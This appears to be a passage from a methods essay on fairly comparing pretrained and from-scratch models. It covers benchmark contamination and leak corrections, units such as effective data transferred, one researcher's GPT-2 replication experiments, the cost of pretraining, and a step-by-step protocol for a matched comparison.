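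Comparing leaked and clean examples within one dataset doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), a pretrained image model scored 14 points higher on pictures with near-copies in its pretraining data than on the rest. But elsewhere in the study, accuracy on leaked pictures was 30%, against 80% on the whole dataset. Seeing a picture in training is unlikely to have lowered accuracy that much, so the leaked pictures were presumably harder to begin with.

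A controlled experiment avoids this by deliberately putting test examples in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes one in which researchers added translation test pairs to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models' scores rose well above their real ability, especially for the larger model and for languages with little data.

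The time-series researchers also planted data, and measured how much the loss on each stretch of rainfall data fell:

improvement = loss before training − loss after training

The loss also fell on rainfall data that had not been planted, by an average of 7.21 nats for one model, so a fall alone isn't evidence of memorisation. Ten planted stretches were therefore compared with 400 that had been left out. One test requires the loss on at least four of the ten to fall further than it did on 95% of the 400, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tests.

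Someone using a downloaded model usually can't run such an experiment, but can look for leaked examples. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives four public language models a few test examples and finds that some of the models write out other test examples word for word. It proposes recalculating the score with every leaked example marked wrong. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 examples right, and 100 of the 1,000 are leaked, of which it gets 95 right. Its score falls from 80% to 70.5%. This is pessimistic, because the model might have answered many of the leaked examples correctly anyway. Dropping them instead gives 705 out of 900, or 78.3%. Neither calculation corrects for undetected leaks, so it is safer to use test data newer than the pretraining data, as Ivanov did.

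### The choice of unit

Even perfectly measured results can rank differently in different units. In this invented example, three tasks have 1,000 training examples each. The fourth column shows how many points a model trained from scratch gains each time the data doubles, and the last shows how many epochs each model needs to reach the from-scratch score.

| Task | From scratch | Pretrained | Points per doubling of data | Extra data that pretraining is worth | Epochs, from scratch and pretrained |
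|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 10 | 1,000 examples | 20 and 10 |
| B | 85% | 89% | 1 | 15,000 examples | 20 and 5 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 2 | None | 40 and 2 |

Pretraining helps most on task A by score, on task B by effective data transferred and on task C by training time. The extra data follows from

extra examples = 1,000 × (2^(gain / points per doubling) − 1)

Effective data transferred is useful for deciding whether to label more data, but when the learning curve is flat, a small error in the measured gain causes a large error in the estimate. Overestimating the gain on task B by one point raises the estimate from 15,000 to 31,000 extra examples, while the same error on task A raises it only from 1,000 to about 1,140. If the model trained from scratch never reaches the pretrained model's score, effective data transferred has no finite value.

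Publishing scores at several dataset sizes helps readers measure the benefit of pretraining as either a gain in score or an amount of data saved. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports scores for 30 tasks at seven sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples, with three random draws of the data. Adding a similar curve for training from scratch would be enough to calculate both measures.

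### A lower loss may not mean a more useful model

Thomas has trained a series of models with the same basic design as GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. His have 163 million because they use separate vocabulary tables for input and output. Several predict held-out web text better than OpenAI's model, but OpenAI's follows instructions better. He tries to find out why in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*

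He fine-tunes each model on example instructions until its validation loss rises, then has it answer new questions. GPT-5.5 scores all the models' answers together, out of 100. The table gives some of the scores from July 2026.

| Model | Loss on held-out web text | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 medium | 3.231 | 42.9 |
| Thomas's, twice as much text | 3.325 | 18.8 |
| Thomas's, same text twice | 3.326 | 18.5 |
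| Thomas's, usual amount of text | 3.419 | 17.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 25.7 |
| Thomas's, early model on general web text | 3.944 | 8.7 |
| Thomas's, early model on educational web text | 4.167 | 17.6 |

An earlier version of the test had a bug. The program was supposed to restore the weights from before the validation loss rose, but it had saved only a reference to the current weights, so it kept the later ones. After Thomas fixed this and used all the validation data, one of his models rose from 11th place to third, though a wrong dropout setting may also have lowered its earlier rank. GPT-2 small stayed second.

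Thomas mainly suspected that his models trailed GPT-2 small because they had less training. He had used about 20 tokens per parameter, while OpenAI probably used many more and may have gone through its text about 42 times. Before training two models for twice as long, he wrote down his predictions: a 90% chance of a lower loss, a 70% chance of better instruction scores than his existing models, and a 90% chance that GPT-2 small would still be ahead. The loss fell as he expected. The instruction scores were about a point higher than the most similar model's, but scores vary by a point or two when GPT-5.5 scores the same answers again, so he couldn't tell whether the extra training had improved them.

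Dropout doesn't seem to be the explanation either, since using it during fine-tuning made most of the models worse, including OpenAI's. Thomas has since turned to the quality of the pretraining text. One reason to suspect it is that the model trained on educational text has the highest loss in the table but about twice the instruction score of its counterpart. Its loss is high partly because the loss test uses general web text. OpenAI's models were also trained on a different collection, so the test probably favours most of Thomas's models.

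His experiments compare pretrained models with each other, not with models trained from scratch on the instructions. But they are a good reason to score models on the task they will be used for. A pretrained model with a disappointing loss may still be the better starting point, and a lower loss on the target text may make no difference to the model's users.

### Whether the cost of pretraining counts

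Fine-tuning a downloaded model looks very cheap because someone else paid for the pretraining. If the same person has to pay for both, pretraining saves money only after enough datasets have used it:

number of datasets = cost of pretraining / (cost of training from scratch − cost of fine-tuning)

Thomas paid about $42 for a typical pretraining run in early 2026, which took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors. If fine-tuning cost $1 per dataset and training from scratch cost $3, he would need 21 datasets to recover the $42. Better accuracy could justify the cost with far fewer datasets.

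The cost of pretraining also depends on the year. In a January 2026 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that training a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks cost about $73, some 600 times less than seven years earlier. Labelled data can be far more expensive than computation. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas estimates that generating 3.2 billion tokens of instructions and answers with a language model would cost $144,000, whereas the web text he used for pretraining was free.

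A fair report therefore lists the resources used for pretraining separately. Readers who can download suitable weights can ignore them, and those with an unusual kind of data can include them.

### A protocol for a matched comparison

The design below compares pretraining with training from scratch on a classification task with at least about 12,000 labelled examples. The numbers are a compromise between precision and cost.

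1. Before training anything, write down the main measure, the smallest difference that would matter and the rule for excluding runs.
2. Remove duplicates and set aside about 2,000 test examples, ideally newer than the pretraining data. Search the pretraining data for them if it is public, and drop any overlap, as Chen and colleagues did with whole datasets.
3. Draw training sets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples, each containing the smaller ones. Repeat the draw three times. Take the validation examples from within each set, so that small datasets don't get a large validation set for free.
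4. Use one architecture and one tokeniser, with pretrained weights in one group and random weights in the other. Add a simple baseline, since a counting rule was enough to match language models on most of the business logs. A self-pretrained group would help to separate a better starting point from outside information.
5. At each size, try 20 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and training length in each group. Let the ranges differ between groups, and extend a range if the best value is at its edge.
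6. Fix the best settings, then train with five new seeds on each of the three draws. Report the mean, the spread and the number of failed runs, and never only the best run.
7. Test both groups on the same examples. Calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the draws, the seeds and the test examples. For text, resample whole documents, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.
8. Publish the score at every size, the effective data transferred where the curves allow it, the training time and the cost of pretraining.

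The two main groups need 5 × 2 × (20 + 15) = 350 training runs. That is realistic for small networks, because the 476 runs in Yadav's main experiment took less than 19 hours of GPU time.
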